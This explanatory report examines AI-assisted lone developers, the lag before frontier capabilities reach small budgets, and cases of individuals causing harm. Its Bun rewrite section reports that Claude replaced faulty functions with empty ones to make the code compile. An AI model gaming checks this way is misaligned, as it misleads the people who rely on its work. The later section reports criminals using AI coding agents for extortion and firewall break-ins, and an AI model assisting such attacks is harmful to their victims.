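It is harder to say what would have happened without these people. Almost nothing would have changed for the first context-extension method, because Meta had it too. Somebody would probably have written a program like llama.cpp within months, since LLaMA was available and compression methods already existed, but home users might have had several incompatible formats. Muon is the least clear case. Its central idea had attracted little interest since 2022, which suggests that a good optimizer could have gone unused for years. But Bernstein and Newhouse were already working on the theory and might have produced something similar without Jordan's contest.

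## Does AI assistance let one person do a team's work?

AI assistance sometimes lets one person do a team's work, if the work is well defined. In May 2026 one engineer supervised AI agents as they translated half a million lines of code in 11 days, a job he thought would have taken three people a year. The average gains researchers have measured are much smaller, and they shrink at every step between writing code and getting people to use it.

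### One person with AI against two without

*The Cybernetic Teammate* reports an experiment with 791 professionals at Procter & Gamble. The researchers randomly assigned them to work on real product development problems alone or in pairs, with or without AI. Each pair had one person from commercial and one from research. People who worked alone with AI did as well as pairs without it.

Orrell reports in *The Surprising Benefits of 'Cooperative' AI* that AI raised the quality of individuals' solutions by 0.37 standard deviations. If the scores follow a bell curve, that would lift an average solution above about 64% of those by people working alone without AI. IADS's *The Cybernetic Teammate* (2025), a summary for retailers, reports that individuals with AI also finished 12% to 16% sooner.

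Singh and Fleming suggest that teams invent better things partly because their members know different things. AI seems able to supply some of that knowledge to a person working alone, but it is less clear whether AI can replace a colleague who argues against a bad idea. The experiment also ended at the proposal stage. Procter & Gamble already had the laboratories, factories and shops to turn a good proposal into a product, while a lone developer has to find equivalents or do without them.

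### Trials with programmers

Early trials of AI coding tools gave conflicting results. In *How much does AI impact development speed?*, Paradis, Grey and colleagues (2024) gave 96 Google engineers the same complex task and estimated that AI cut the time it took by about 21%, with a wide margin of error. In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) at METR, an organisation that tests what AI systems can do, asked 16 developers to list tasks in projects they had worked on for five years on average. The researchers randomly allowed or banned AI for each of the 246 tasks. The developers took 19% longer with AI, but afterwards believed it had made them 20% faster.

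That result is now out of date, because the tools have improved a great deal. METR began a second trial in August 2025 (METR, 2026). Ten developers from the first trial took an estimated 18% less time with AI, and 47 new ones took an estimated 4% less. Both estimates are compatible with no effect. METR calls the data unreliable, mainly because the people who liked AI most didn't want to work without it. Between 30% and 50% of the developers said they held back some tasks in case they had to do them without AI. One said he avoided tasks that would take him 2 hours with AI and 20 hours without it. The true gain was therefore probably larger.

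Nobody in the second trial seems to have become several times faster. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) estimated a 25% speed-up for the developer who gained most. But the same problem applies, since anyone who gained far more had good reason not to take part.

Self-reported gains are much larger. In a survey of 349 technical workers, METR (2026) found that the typical respondent claimed to work three times as fast with AI but to produce only 1.4 to 2 times as much value. The difference makes sense if people use AI for tasks they would otherwise have skipped, such as making an optional interactive chart. Even the lower figures may be too high. Seven respondents claimed at least a tenfold gain in value on two or more questions, and METR concluded that the two whose public work it could check had both exaggerated.

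### A company that tried to double its output

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a mid-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company's technology chief set a target of doubling accepted pull requests per engineer within a year. The company paid for unlimited use of AI tools, so conditions for raising output with AI were close to ideal.

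By April 2026 the average active developer was writing 44.3 pull requests a month, 2.09 times the 21.2 in early 2025, but other changes at the company may have contributed. To isolate the effect of AI, He and colleagues compared the change in each developer's output with the change among colleagues whose AI use stayed the same over those months. If a developer's output rises by 50% after she starts using AI, while those colleagues' output rises by 20%, the estimated effect of AI is a factor of 1.5/1.2, or 1.25. Their main estimate for April 2026 is a factor of 1.46.

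At that rate, two developers do the work of three. This is a large gain, but it doesn't let one person do a team's work. Output rose by about 12% when a developer first used AI, and most of the remaining gain came over months of further use. Developers may have improved with practice, but the models were also improving, and He and colleagues couldn't separate the two effects. They also didn't randomise who used AI, so they are more confident that the gain is real than of its exact size.

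One of their results should encourage lone developers, who usually start without existing code. Starting to use AI raised output by 44% in code collections created since 2022, but by only 12% in older ones, and the 12% increase could have been chance. Developers have to understand the decisions behind old code before they change it. But the newer collections also used more modern programming languages, so age may not be the whole reason for the difference.

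Averages could hide days on which one person does the work of several. Epoch AI looked for such days among 41 core contributors to Codex, OpenAI's coding harness. It used three language models to estimate how long each accepted change would have taken an experienced engineer without AI. In the second quarter of 2026, 8% of the contributors' working days produced an estimated 24 hours' worth of work or more, equal to three people working eight hours each. A year earlier the share was 2%, though that figure came from only 101 days. On three-quarters of days in 2026 the estimate was below 12 hours, even for people who build a leading AI coding tool. Epoch AI treats these figures as upper limits on the time saved, because without AI the engineers would have built less or built something else.

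### Where the extra code goes

Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with someone similarly active in the same week a year earlier, when fewer people used such tools privately. The table shows the estimated effect of adopting three kinds of tool: autocomplete, agents that work alongside the developer, and agents that work unattended.

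| What the developer produces | Output relative to no AI tools |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Files changed | 3.9 times |
| Commits | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases | 1.3 times |

Someone who writes 17 times as much code releases only 30% more software. Part of the difference arises because AI tends to write longer code for the same task, but that doesn't explain why commits rise by 180% and releases by only 30%.

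Demirer and colleagues think human effort is the bottleneck. In their model, each stage combines what the previous stage produced with human work. Using the values that best fit their data, the standard equation for this is:

Y = (0.75X⁻³ + 0.25H⁻³)^(−1/3)

X is the amount arriving from the previous stage, H is human effort at this stage, and Y is this stage's output, all measured relative to their levels before AI. If X doubles and H stays at 1, Y rises to (0.75/8 + 0.25)^(−1/3), or about 1.43. As X grows without limit, the first term approaches zero and Y approaches 1.59, so without more human effort, no amount of code can raise this stage's output by more than 59%.

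The loss then repeats at every stage. Autocomplete raised lines of code to 3.28 times their old level. Applying the equation five times, once for each later row of the table, gives 9% more releases, and Demirer and colleagues observed 10%. This match doesn't independently confirm the equation, because they chose its values to fit those figures. Agents did better than the equation predicts, probably because they take over some of the later stages, such as preparing a pull request. The gap between gains in code and gains in releases may therefore narrow as agents improve.

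The same pattern may hold inside the AI companies. Anthropic reported that its staff merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, calculated that if the new code is as good as the old, each researcher's total output is at least a bit more than double what it was, though some of his colleagues disagree.

Releasing more software doesn't necessarily mean more people use it. Demirer and colleagues found that the number of new apps in Apple's App Store rose from between 30,000 and 50,000 a month before the spring of 2025 to about 100,000 in April 2026. The number of new Chrome extensions more than doubled from its 2023 level. But the total use of each month's new apps during their first three months didn't grow in any of the stores. On Apple's store, the share of new apps with fewer than ten ratings after three months rose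 from about 79% to 86%.

They conclude that most of the additional apps hardly reach anyone, which seems right. But the figures are also consistent with more individuals finding a small audience. If the number of new apps doubled while the share with at least ten ratings fell from 21% to 14%, the number with at least ten ratings would still rise by a third. Much of what lone developers make is also not in app stores. OpenClaw and llama.cpp spread through GitHub, and a program that somebody writes only for herself can be useful even if nobody downloads it.

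### Half a million lines in 11 days

Bun is a program that runs JavaScript, the main language of the Web, outside a browser. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, Jarred Sumner (2026) explains how he had Claude translate it from the programming language Zig into Rust. Bun kept crashing or wasting memory. In Zig, programmers must make sure the software releases each piece of memory exactly once, and Bun's programmers sometimes got this wrong in its 535,496 lines of code. Rust's compiler rejects code with many such mistakes before the program can run.

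Sumner first spent about three hours discussing with Claude how to express Zig's patterns in Rust, and Claude wrote up the conclusions as a guide. He tried the process on three files before starting on all 1,448. He then ran about 50 workflows, which are automated loops of agents, with up to 64 copies of Claude working at once. One copy translated a file. Two others, which saw only the new code and were told to assume it was wrong, looked for faults, and another fixed them. When all the files were done, the agents worked through about 16,000 compiler errors and then the failing tests. Sumner merged the result on May 14, 11 days after starting.

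The agents needed an expert to watch them. Early on, several copies of Claude ran commands that interfered with one another's work. Later, when Sumner wanted the code to compile, Claude replaced some of the faulty functions with empty ones. He noticed and changed the instructions.

He also started with a program that already did everything the new one had to do, which few new projects have. The agents could compare the two versions line by line. Bun's tests were in a third language, TypeScript, so they worked equally well on the Rust version. On one operating system they made almost 1.4 million checks. A developer who is inventing a product has no such tests, because she is still deciding what it should do.

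The work would have cost about $165,000 at Anthropic's public prices. That is much less than three engineers cost for a year, but far more than most people can spend on a side project. Sumner doesn't say who paid. Anthropic presumably did, since it had bought Bun in December 2025 and employed him, and he used a version of Claude Fable 5 that it hadn't yet released. It would have paid much less than $165,000, because it doesn't charge itself a profit. Sumner was one engineer, but he had a very rich employer, so he wasn't a lone developer.

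The result seems good. By July, Sumner's team had found and fixed 19 faults caused by the translation, and the new version fixed 128 old ones. Anthropic has shipped the new version inside Claude Code since June. Willison (2026) found supporting evidence in his own copy of Claude Code, which contained the version number of a Bun release that wasn't yet out.

Three engineer-years is still a misleading measure of what Anthropic gained. Sumner writes that he would never have stopped other work for a year to do the translation by hand, and would have kept fixing the bugs one at a time. The real gain was a more reliable Bun. Sumner was pleased that "barely anyone noticed" the change in Claude Code.

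His earlier work on Bun is a better example of one person's influence. He wrote the first version alone in a year, starting in 2021, without AI. Programmers now download Bun more than 22 million times a month, and Claude Code depends on it. The AI-assisted translation took far less of his time, but it could reach so many people only because the first version already had.

### Review, maintenance and trust

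Somebody has to check the additional code. At the company that He and colleagues studied, the number of pull requests grew to 3.1 times what it had been, while the number of reviewers grew to only 1.5 times. The share of pull requests that any human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written human comment fell from about 39% to 21%. By the end, automated reviewers covered 84% of pull requests. The company didn't undo more of its changes than before, so quality evidently didn't collapse, but that measure misses slower damage, such as code that nobody understands.

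Public projects are also cutting back on review. *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that most pull requests written by people with AI closed without any explicit review, and that maintainers approved those from outsiders faster than those from core members. In open-source AI projects, *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) found that someone other than the author reviewed about 80% of pull requests with no sign of AI, and that the rate was typically 8 percentage points lower for those with traces of AI. That gap disappears after weighting by contributor, so a few very active people probably account for it.

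A lone developer can avoid the queue because her own project needs nobody else's approval, but that also means nobody else checks her work. She can ask a second copy of the model to look for faults, as Sumner did, and it will catch many of them. It is less likely to catch a mistaken idea about what the software should do, especially if she gives both copies the same mistaken instructions.

Maintenance grows with the number of users as well as the amount of code. People report faults, ask for features and use the software in ways its author did not expect. Agents can do some of this work. At Bun, an automated tester finds bugs and passes them to Claude, which writes a fix, but a human still reviews each fix. OpenClaw's maintainers also had AI help, but they fell behind before version 2.0.

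AI models help less with earning users' trust than with writing code. A polished website and tidy code used to suggest months of work, but now they may take an afternoon. Users who can't inspect the code will probably rely more on the developer's reputation or on a company's name. If so, AI assistance helps developers with a track record, such as Steinberger, more than it helps newcomers.

### Does adoption have to be slow?

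In their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor gave a more general reason to expect delay. They distinguish between inventing AI methods, building products with them, and adopting those products. Adoption, they argue, can go only as fast as people and organisations change how they work. Factories took decades to benefit fully from electric motors because owners had to rearrange whole buildings, not just replace the steam engine. Regulation and caution slow adoption further in fields such as medicine, where mistakes can kill people.

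Hundreds of millions of people started using chatbots within a couple of years, but Narayanan and Kapoor argue that using a tool at all is different from using it heavily. They cite a survey in which 40% of American adults had used generative AI by August 2024, though it accounted for at most 3.5% of working hours.

This reply no longer holds for programmers. He and colleagues cite a 2026 survey in which over 70% of developers said they used AI every day. At the company they studied, the share of pull requests labelled as AI-written rose from almost zero to about 90% in roughly a year. Claude Code's signature alone was on more than 5% of all public commits on GitHub by early 2026, a year after its release. OpenClaw went from almost unknown to an estimated 3 million monthly users in about three months.

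Narayanan and Kapoor's argument holds up better on the benefits of AI tools, which can arrive slowly even when the tools spread quickly. A company with unlimited AI budgets and a public target took ten months to double its output, saw little change in its older code and had to reorganise its reviews. App users haven't increased their use of new apps.

Programmers are also unusually easy to reach because they often choose their own tools, can see within minutes whether code runs, and can usually reverse a bad change. A hospital has none of these advantages. A lone developer can therefore win over programmers and enthusiasts in weeks, but organisations usually want security checks, support and somebody to hold responsible. OpenClaw relied on larger companies for much of this.

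## How quickly do frontier capabilities reach someone with a small budget?

Someone with a small budget may be able to rent a frontier model on the day it comes out, if its owner lets her. She can usually download a comparable model within a year. If she wants to train her own, she may have to wait five years or more until she can afford it, and by then the companies will have more capable models.

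### Why costs can fall without the gap closing

Training gets cheaper because chips do more calculations per dollar and because better algorithms need fewer calculations to reach the same result. Pilz and colleagues combine the two in one equation:

p = fₐ(fₕ(i))

Here i is the money spent on training, fₕ converts it into a number of operations, and fₐ converts the operations into the model's performance, p, such as its accuracy on a test. Both functions improve over time, sometimes very fast. Training a program that correctly classifies 93% of the photographs in ImageNet, a standard collection, cost more than $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021.

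The improvements let more people afford a given level of performance (the access effect) and increase the performance that a given budget buys (the performance effect). The performance effect benefits everyone, including people who were already ahead.

Pilz and colleagues consider three groups: large compute investors, who spend heavily to advance the frontier; secondary actors, such as companies with moderate budgets; and compute-limited actors, such as individuals and academics. Suppose a useful capability appears once a model's performance passes some threshold. The large investors reach that threshold first. After more improvements, secondary actors can afford to reach it, and eventually so can an individual. By then, the same improvements have taken the large investors well past it.

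This simple version of the model assumes that everyone's spending stays constant and that everyone benefits equally from new methods. Both assumptions make the individual's position look better than it is. According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. Large companies also keep discoveries to themselves. OpenAI described the design and training data of GPT-2 in 2019, but published almost nothing of the kind about GPT-4 in 2023.

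Being a few years behind matters less for tasks where extra performance stops being useful, so individuals can catch up there. Programs have read handwritten digits with over 99% accuracy since the early 2000s, and a billion dollars would buy hardly any improvement. The same is true of voice controls that only have to recognise a fixed set of commands. In financial trading, by contrast, a tiny advantage can be worth a lot of money, and a model that is slightly behind may be useless.

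Pilz and colleagues also expect a capability to be used in more ways once it reaches individuals, because individuals have more varied interests than companies. The hobbyists' versions of Stable Diffusion are a good example, though the hobbyists didn't have to train a model from scratch.

### How many years is the delay?

If the cost of a capability falls g-fold every year, something that costs C now will cost C/gᵗ after t years. Setting that equal to a budget B and solving for t gives the delay:

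t = ln(C/B) / ln(g)

GPT-4 reportedly cost up to $100 million to train. The table shows how long it would take before someone with $10,000 or $100,000 could afford a capability that initially cost that much.

| Yearly fall in cost (g) | Budget of $10,000 | Budget of $100,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 8.4 years | 6.3 years |
| 6-fold | 5.1 years | 3.9 years |
| 16-fold | 3.3 years | 2.5 years |

These figures are illustrations, not forecasts. The formula assumes that g stays the same for years, and it covers only the computing for one successful training run, not data, salaries or failed attempts. It shows that the rate matters more than the budget. At a 3-fold fall, ten times the money shortens the wait by about two years, while doubling the rate to 6-fold shortens it by more than three.

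The delay also grows if the leading models become more expensive to train. Suppose that g is 6 and the cost of the best training run quadruples every year, as Epoch AI finds Anthropic's total computing bill does. Each year's best model then takes ln(4)/ln(6), or about 0.77 years, longer to reach the individual than the previous year's did. Models built one year apart would reach her 1.77 years apart, so she would keep getting better models but fall further behind. This probably exaggerates the effect, because no company can quadruple its spending for long and Anthropic's bill includes the cost of serving customers.

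### Why estimates of g disagree

Estimates disagree partly because they count different things. Epoch AI estimates that developers need about six times less training compute each year to reach the same capability, but that figure leaves out cheaper chips. Pilz and colleagues cite evidence that machine-learning chips double their performance per dollar roughly every two years, or improve about 1.4-fold a year. Multiplying the two rates gives a g of about 8.5 and a delay of 4.3 years for the $10,000 budget.

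Estimates for older, narrower tasks are lower. The compute needed for image classification halved every nine months between 2012 and 2022, a 2.5-fold reduction each year. With cheaper chips included, the cost fell about 3.6-fold a year. *Catch up algorithmic progress might actually be 60 per year*, a post on the forum LessWrong, proposes a much higher figure, which would cut the delay to little more than two years.

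Part of the difference comes from measuring the cost of catching up. A developer who matches an existing model knows that it can be done and may be able to train on a better model's output, so her costs can fall much faster than those of someone attempting it for the first time. The rate at which catch-up costs fall is more relevant to an individual, but it depends heavily on which models are compared.

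Estimates of how quickly the compute needed to match a given model falls depend heavily on which models are compared, as Epoch AI's published scores and compute figures show. GPT-4 took about 2.1 × 10²⁵ operations to train. In December 2024, 21 months after its release, DeepSeek-V3 scored clearly higher with less than a sixth of the compute, which implies a fall of at least 2.9-fold a year. But Google's small Gemma 2 9B came within about two points of GPT-4's June 2023 version after 15 months, with a forty-ninth of the compute, which implies a fall of about 22-fold a year. Gemma learned partly by imitating a larger Google model, and its compute figure excludes the compute used to train that model. An individual without a larger model to imitate couldn't expect to do as well.

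Reasoning models, which write out long chains of working before they answer, move some of the cost from training to use. A commenter on the LessWrong post notes that training compute used to be a good stand-in for the total cost of a capability and no longer is. Even if a model is cheap to train, running it on the problems someone wants to solve may be expensive.

### Seven years of repeating GPT-2

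The best-measured case is GPT-2, because people keep training models to the same standard and publishing the bill. OpenAI trained the largest version in 2019 on 32 of Google's chips. Andrej Karpathy has since reproduced it several times using a rented machine with eight Nvidia H100 chips:

| Date | Training time | Approximate cost |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 168 hours | $43,000 |
| Mid-2024 | 24 hours | $672 |
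| January 2026 | 3.04 hours | $73 |
| March 2026 | 2.02 hours | $48 |

The 2024 figures come from *Former Tesla AI Director reproduces GPT-2 in 24 hours for only $672* (Tom's Hardware), and the last row comes from *nanochat* (Karpathy, 2025), free training code that Karpathy maintains. Willison (2026) quotes Karpathy's calculation that the cost had fallen 600-fold by January, or about 2.5-fold a year.

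Shorter training time accounts for more of the drop in cost than the lower hourly price of the chips. OpenAI's chips cost $256 an hour and Karpathy's cost $24, a factor of about 11. Training time fell by a factor of 55, because of faster chips as well as better methods. In *Beating GPT-2 for <<$100*, Karpathy credits hardware, software, algorithms (including Muon) and cleaner training text. In March 2026 he and another contributor switched to a dataset from Nvidia, and the training time fell from 2.76 hours to 2.02.

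By these figures, the cost fell about 2.3-fold a year up to 2024 and more than 4-fold a year from then until January 2026. The two periods aren't strictly comparable, because the 2024 run reproduced the original model, while the later ones only had to beat its average score on 22 tests. Competition probably also helped lower the cost, since many of the improvements came from the contest that produced Muon, and few other models have had so many people trying to make them cheaper.

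If training costs fell 2.5-fold a year, the cost of training GPT-4 would take ten years to drop from $100 million to $10,000. GPT-2 is also a very modest model. Karpathy compares using his version to talking to a kindergartener. Training that version takes about 4 × 10¹⁹ operations, and training GPT-4 took roughly 500,000 times as many. At the price per operation of his $73 run, and without better algorithms, the computing to train GPT-4 would still cost about $38 million.

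### Downloading a model instead

The relevant delay is how long an open-weight model takes to match the best closed model. Almost nobody has to wait for training costs to fall, because some companies release open-weight models.

Epoch AI measured how far open-weight models trail the best models using its Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score. For each day from January 1 to May 28, 2026, it took the best open-weight model available and found the most recent date when the best model of any kind was not significantly better. The average lag was four months, slightly more than the three months it found for 2023 to 2025. The average gap in score was 8 points, similar to the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

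"Not significantly better" is a generous test, because the open model passes if it comes out ahead in at least 5% of statistical re-runs of the comparison. When Epoch AI required the open model to have the higher score, the lag grew to six months. Kimi K2.6, which Moonshot AI released in April 2026, scored 151.6, just above the eight-month-old GPT-5 but below the five-month-old Gemini 3 Pro.

Even six months may underestimate the lag. Open-weight models tend to do worse on tests whose questions are private, plausibly because their developers tune them more heavily to public tests. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, put the lag at four to six months on public tests and eight to ten months on private ones. It also found that the lag had grown since DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025. Some of the estimates from private tests may be too high, because testers often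 run open models through outside hosting companies, which can set them up badly, and because some developers of closed models had access to part of the private test material.

The lag can be different in a single field. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models on breaking into computer systems. Its paper *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reported in July 2026 that the lag had shrunk to four to seven months, down from six to ten for most of 2025. GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from Z.ai (also known as Zhipu AI), matched a four-month-old Claude model on 70 short tasks. On a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, it got only as far as a Claude model that was nearly seven months old. AISI warns against applying the four-to-seven-month estimate to other capabilities. CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI, thought that GLM-5.2 was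 probably the best open-weight model in this field when it came out, but still significantly behind the strongest closed American models.

The narrowing may not have lasted. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an October 2026 study that put the lag in the same field at six to seven months, using Z.ai's newer GLM-5.3. The two organisations use different tests, so the figures don't show whether the lag is growing or shrinking. For capabilities in general, six to ten months seems a safer estimate than four.

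All these figures describe gaps that open models have already closed. They don't show when an open model will match today's best closed one, particularly after a sudden jump like the one AISI saw in two closed models in April 2026. The lag also depends on companies continuing to give away models they spent a great deal to make. If they stopped, individuals would again have to wait for training costs to fall.

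### What it takes to run one

The parameters are free, but the largest models don't fit on a home computer. At about 4.5 bits each, as in llama.cpp's basic format, Kimi K2's trillion parameters take up more than 560 GB. An H100 chip has 80 GB of memory, so the model needs seven or eight of them, plus memory for the user's text. At the $24 an hour that Karpathy pays for eight, four hours of use costs about $96 and a month of continuous use more than $17,000.

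Most people would do better to pay a hosting company, which divides the cost among many customers. AISI estimated that one attempt at its simulated attack, using 100 million tokens, cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro at the developers' advertised prices. But an individual who uses a host again depends on a company that can refuse to serve her as easily as Anthropic can.

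Epoch AI found in August 2025 that a single gaming chip costing less than $2,500 could run open models as good as the best of 6 to 12 months earlier, according to a copy of the study on Longterm Wiki. These models had up to about 40 billion parameters, which take up 22.5 GB at 4.5 bits each. Epoch AI cautions that developers of small models are more likely to tune them for particular tests, so the real delay may be somewhat longer. Even so, waiting a year or two and spending $2,500 is a far better option than any in the table of training costs.

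Renting also gets cheaper. *The Price of Progress* (2025), by researchers at MIT, found that the price of reaching a given score on tests of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and programming fell 5- to 10-fold a year. At that rate, a task that costs $100 in rented computing would cost $1 after two to three years. It also found, however, that much of the progress at the frontier had come from models that cost more to run. Each year, a developer with a fixed budget can more easily afford the previous year's best results, but may still be unable to afford the newest ones.

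### Could one person train a transformative model?

A transformative model is one that would change the economy about as much as the industrial revolution did. If training one takes today's methods and more computing than GPT-4, one person can't do it. At the price per operation of Karpathy's $73 training run, $10,000 buys about 5.5 × 10²¹ operations. GPT-4, released in 2023, needed nearly 4,000 times as many. An individual could train a transformative model only if today's methods use far more computing than necessary.

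John Carmack, the programmer behind the video games Doom and Quake, thinks one person could write the code for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most of the intellectual work people do. In 2022 he started a small company, Keen Technologies, to work on AGI. He told the podcaster Lex Fridman that year that the code would probably run to tens of thousands of lines, not millions. He thought that only a handful of important ideas were missing, each simple enough to write on the back of an envelope. One of his reasons is that human DNA holds the instructions for building the whole body, including the brain, in less than a gigabyte of information.

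Steven Byrnes, a physicist who studies the brain to make AI safer, reaches a similar conclusion and finds it frightening. In *Foom & Doom* (2025), he expects somebody to discover a fairly simple learning algorithm like the one in the human brain, and argues that this, rather than language models, will lead to the most powerful AI. He thinks that once the algorithm works at all, getting from an unimpressive program to a superhuman one would take little further research and very little computing.

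A rough calculation shows why this isn't absurd. If the brain does the equivalent of 10¹⁴ operations a second, a figure in the range Byrnes considers plausible, twenty years of learning takes about 6 × 10²² operations. That would cost around $115,000 at the price of Karpathy's run. If the brain does ten times as much, the cost would be a little over $1 million. A small company could afford either, and some individuals could afford the first. But nobody knows how many operations the brain does, and the calculation assumes that someone has already found the algorithm.

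Developing a method can cost far more than using it. The first version of AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, took about 10²⁰ operations to train, according to Pilz and colleagues. At Karpathy's price, that much computing would cost less than $200. But a team of specialists at a rich company had to work out what to train, and the $200 covers only the final run, not their failed attempts.

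Karpathy tries most of his ideas on a small model that takes about five minutes, or $2, to train. Many, but not all, of the ideas that work there also work on larger models. He found that settings tuned on a small model may not carry over, and advises checking them at the intended size. A developer could test 1,000 ideas this way for $2,000 and might find 20 that look promising. If the only way to tell which of them matter were to train a model the size of GPT-4, checking all 20 would cost about $760 million. A company would first use intermediate-sized models to rule most of them out, but even training those would soon exhaust an individual's budget.

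Carmack and Byrnes could reply that a really important idea wouldn't need such a test, because it would make a small model strikingly better. The transformer, the design behind almost all current language models, offers some precedent. Eight researchers, nearly all of them at Google, published it in 2017. Their best version trained for three and a half days on eight chips and translated better than its rivals. But nobody could have learned from that experiment how well transformers would write essays or computer programs. Other people found that out by spending vastly more on computing. The dispute is largely about whether the missing ideas would noticeably improve a cheap model or whether their benefits, like much of what made the transformer important, would appear only after far more spending.

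Even someone who discovers a new algorithm might not stay ahead. If she publishes it, companies with 10,000 times her computing power can use it to train something better than she can, which is the performance effect. If she keeps it secret, she leads only until somebody else finds it. Pilz and colleagues expect new methods to spread through leaks and independent discovery, and large companies may be able to assign more and better AI researchers to the problem. She could keep her lead if the algorithm needed so little computing power that having more hardly helped. She could also keep it if the first such system improved itself faster than anyone could copy it, a possibility Byrnes takes seriously.

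The best evidence for Carmack and Byrnes would be a model that someone outside the large companies trained for $100,000 or less, and that learned unfamiliar jobs about as quickly as a person. It would have to do well on private tests in many fields, and another small group should be able to repeat the result. Jolicoeur-Martineau's Tiny Recursive Model was cheap enough but wouldn't qualify, because it can only do one kind of puzzle.

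Evidence that there is no cheap brain-like algorithm left to find would accumulate more slowly. Such an algorithm would seem less likely to exist if new candidates kept doing well on small models but their advantage shrank with each tenfold increase in computing. It would also seem less likely if the most capable models all came from the biggest spenders for another decade. They have so far, but this is weaker evidence than it looks, because the biggest spenders have also employed most of the people trying to build such models.

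## When does wider access make one person dangerous?

Wider access makes one person dangerous when it removes the last hard step between her and a harm that nobody can quickly stop or repair. Some criminals seem to have reached that point in attacking badly protected computer networks. Nobody has shown that an amateur has reached it with biological weapons, but the best evidence comes from AI models more than a year old.

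People can do harm by three routes:

- A malicious user sets out to hurt somebody with a tool that already exists.
- A developer releases a tool that other people misuse.
- A careless developer releases a tool that does damage she never intended.

Wider access adds possible attackers, inexperienced developers, and people who might misuse what those developers release. More than one of these groups can contribute to the harm from a single project. OpenClaw's early security failures were partly due to carelessness, and criminals then used its skills registry to spread programs that stole passwords.

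### One wrong number in a worm

The best-known careless developer is Robert Tappan Morris. On the evening of November 2, 1988, when he was a 23-year-old graduate student at Cornell, he released a worm, a program that copies itself from one computer to another. The FBI's *The Morris Worm* (2018) estimates that within 24 hours it had reached 6,000 of the roughly 60,000 computers then on the internet. The worm didn't destroy files, but it slowed many machines until they were useless.

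Morris had tried to prevent this. The worm checked whether each computer already had a copy, and normally moved on if it did. He worried that other programmers would make their computers falsely report having a copy, so he had the worm copy itself anyway one time in seven. He badly underestimated how often the worm would check the same computer. A computer that reported having a copy 70 times in a night would end up running about ten extra copies, each of which also searched for other machines. Shutting a computer down stopped the copies running on it, but people typically did that only once every week or two.

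A friend of Morris sent out an anonymous apology with instructions for stopping the worm, but the network was so badly disrupted that few people received it in time. Researchers at Purdue and Berkeley took 72 hours to halt the worm, according to the World Economic Forum's *30 years ago, the world's first cyberattack set the stage for modern cybersecurity challenges* (2018), and cleanup cost hundreds or thousands of dollars per machine. Even at $500 each, cleaning up 6,000 machines would cost $3 million. Morris received three years' probation and a fine of about $10,000.

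Robert Morris was a very good programmer, and a colleague who looked at his worm's one-in-seven rule might have caught the mistake. AI assistance now lets much weaker programmers release software that nobody else has checked. The danger depends mostly on how many machines the software reaches before somebody notices the problem.

### DeepNude and its copies

In June 2019 an anonymous programmer who called himself Alberto released DeepNude, a program that turned a photograph of a clothed woman into a realistic fake nude. He had built it on pix2pix, an image-conversion method that researchers at Berkeley had published with its code. After the news site Motherboard wrote about the program, visitors overwhelmed his website. He withdrew DeepNude the next day, saying that people were too likely to misuse it.

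By then other people had copies, and some posted the code online. In October 2020 the security firm Sensity reported that a Telegram bot, apparently based on DeepNude, had made fake nudes of more than 100,000 women, some of whom looked under 18. When San Francisco's city attorney sued the operators of 16 similar websites in 2024, he said the sites had received 200 million visits in six months.

Alberto probably made little difference to whether such software exists. The method was public, and a Reddit user had already started a craze for face-swapped pornography in 2017. Alberto may have brought fake nudes forward by only some months, but women were still harmed in those months, and he couldn't undo the program's release.

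DeepNude also did what its developer designed it to do, so "misuse" is too generous a word for the harm it caused. Bitcoin is a better example of a tool that other people misused. It made ransomware much more profitable, though most bitcoin owners don't use it for extortion. A developer can foresee the harm from a tool like DeepNude from its description, but with a general-purpose tool she has to guess what strangers will do, and most of them will do nothing wrong.

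### One attacker, seventeen victims

The clearest case of someone using AI maliciously dates from the summer of 2025. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2025) describes a criminal who used Claude Code to steal data and threaten to expose it. The criminal hit at least 17 organisations within a month, according to OODA Loop's *Vibe hacking is now a top AI threat*. The targets included health care providers, emergency services, religious institutions and government bodies. The Japan Times (2025) reports ransom demands of $75,000 to $500,000.

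Jacob Klein, who runs Anthropic's threat intelligence team, said that a single person could now do what might once have taken a team, but he was talking about attackers who were already sophisticated. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2025) also says that someone with only basic coding skills was selling ransomware that AI had written. That case is closer to the fear that AI will turn beginners into criminals.

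Anthropic can describe these cases well because it can see what its customers ask Claude to do, but it is less able to judge what the same people would have managed without Claude. Capable individuals could already attack many organisations at once without an AI agent. In 2019, for example, Paige Thompson, a former Amazon engineer, was arrested for taking data from Capital One on about 100 million Americans, and prosecutors said she had also taken data from more than 30 other organisations. The extortion case therefore shows that AI can do much of the work in a serious crime, but it doesn't show how much uplift the criminal received (how much using AI improved their success).

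In February 2026, Amazon's security researchers reported that a Russian-speaking individual or small group with limited skills had used commercial AI services to get into more than 600 firewalls in over 55 countries in about five weeks. The attackers relied on weak passwords, and when they met a well-defended network, they usually moved on to an easier one. AI apparently let them attack many more targets without making them much better at attacking hard ones.

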